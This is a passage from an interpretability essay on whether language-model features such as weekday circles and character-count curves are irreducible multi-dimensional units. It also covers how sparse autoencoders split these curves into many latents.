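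Gupta and colleagues also moved activations steadily around the ring in an early layer. Later layers responded little to movement near each day but sharply to movement between days, which suggests seven separate states. However, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report smooth changes in output between Wednesday and Thursday, and Gupta and colleagues saw smoother changes when they steered in layers close to the output.

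If the days of the week are seven separate points on a circle, they don't fit the definition of irreducibility cleanly. A straight line can pass through two of the points, so if the days are equally common, the feature is strictly a mixture with w = 2/7 and is irreducible only to a degree. Someone who prefers one-dimensional features could list seven of them, all in the same plane, and treat the circle as showing which days are alike.

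### Counting characters

A quantity with many possible values makes a better case for a continuous feature. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to estimate how many characters the current line already contains.

The average activations for values of this count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and describing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A linear probe, which uses a single direction, still explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

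The extra dimensions help the model compare the count i with the line width k. An attention head compares two vectors by a dot product. If each quantity were a number along one direction, the result would be proportional to ik, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two are equal. If they are angles on a circle instead, the dot product is

cos θᵢ cos θₖ + sin θᵢ sin θₖ = cos(θᵢ − θₖ)

which is largest when the angles match. Rotating one circle slightly moves the peak to the point where the line is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the actual curves. Before the rotation, the best-matching count and width had a cosine similarity of about 0.25, and afterwards it was close to 1. A curve also keeps 150 counts distinguishable without the very long vectors that a single line would need.

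This is stronger evidence for a multi-dimensional unit than the circle of days, because it explains what the model gains from the extra dimensions. But it comes from one model and one task, and Gurnee and colleagues chose a task the model does well.

### How autoencoders tile a curve

An autoencoder represented the character count with ten latents, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths showed where the count lay between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but they call the extra effort of understanding the count through latents a "complexity tax", because the latents break one quantity into many interacting pieces.

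The sparsity penalty encourages this fragmentation. Suppose latents of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, with an angle φ between neighbours. Reconstructing a point on a latent's direction takes an activity of 1, while reconstructing a point halfway between two latents takes activities that sum to 1/cos(φ/2). That sum is 1.41 with four latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Enlarging the dictionary therefore reduces the penalty a little further each time, and the loss has no term for treating the circle as a single unit.

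Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when an autoencoder could use so many latents on curves that it misses other features. In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a curve with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, an ever larger share of new latents goes to refining common curves instead of finding rarer features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a curve, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

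We don't know whether this happens in practice. When Michaud and colleagues let the points' distance from the centre vary, their toy autoencoders stopped adding latents to the curve early on. Points on the circles in GPT-2 also vary in their distance from the centre, so autoencoders trained on real models may stop early too.

Bhalla and colleagues studied five types of autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B. The autoencoders spread each curve over many partly redundant latents, although a circle in a plane would ideally need only a small, fixed group spanning the plane. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, and so became active once a decade, while others responded to the decade. Different training runs can divide the same curve in different places, which may be one reason they produce different latents.

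These results also cast doubt on grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did. Latents that span a plane can be perpendicular, and latents for distant parts of a curve needn't point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping latents by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other. This recovered curves for temperature and colour, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

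When a model represents counts along a curve, feature splitting can therefore replace a latent for counts of 35 to 55 with more specific ones, such as one for 40 to 45. These narrower latents aren't simpler parts from which the model builds the count. In this case, enlarging the dictionary to find irreducible units would take researchers further from them.

Some newer autoencoders use a small subspace as the unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups latents into blocks and, in two of its three designs, keeps only the few blocks with the largest overall activity. Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change that activity, so training selects a subspace without favouring any direction in it. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a colour circle that activates as one unit. Researchers still have to choose the block size, although *Subspace-Aware Sparse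 Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that lets a block use fewer dimensions than it has. A two-dimensional block could also combine two separate features, such as "blue" and "square", because activating one block is sparser than activating two. Researchers would therefore still need to test each block for separability.

### Does a circle have parts?

A circle is irreducible under the definition because its two coordinates depend on each other, although a critic could call it a composite of two one-dimensional features. A blue object can be any shape, but fixing one coordinate of a point on a circle leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no rotation removes this dependence. The choice of axes is also arbitrary, whereas "blue" and "square" correspond to particular directions. The circle needs two dimensions, but it can represent a single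 quantity, the angle.

I think this reply answers the argument from coordinates alone, but not if the network uses one coordinate by itself. On a circle of months, the direction from July to January could serve as a feature for "winter", and a later layer might use only that direction to predict the word "snow". Applying the definition can't reveal this because it is purely statistical and involves no interventions, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge.

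The test also measures independence on a chosen set of inputs, so its result can change even if the network's weights stay the same. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature, which is reasonable for places scattered across a map. But if every text were about a town on the coast of Iceland, the two coordinates would trace a ring, and the test would find one irreducible feature. If every text mentioned either Monday or Thursday, the circle of days would shrink to two points, and one direction would be enough to represent them.

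Using a broad collection of text reduces the problem, but then hardly any two features are exactly independent. Researchers must judge how much dependence to tolerate, and the indices measure only how reducible a feature is.

Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition based on what the network does. It uses the smallest subspace that fully controls the answers to a set of prompts, so that swapping this part of the activation between two prompts also swaps their answers. The subspace is reducible if the network could process two parts of it separately, add the results and still give the same answers. They didn't adopt this as their main definition because it requires a particular set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search. Whether a feature counts as reducible would also depend on the task. Working out what day it will be in three days may require the whole circle,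 but a single direction could be enough to tell whether a day falls on the weekend.
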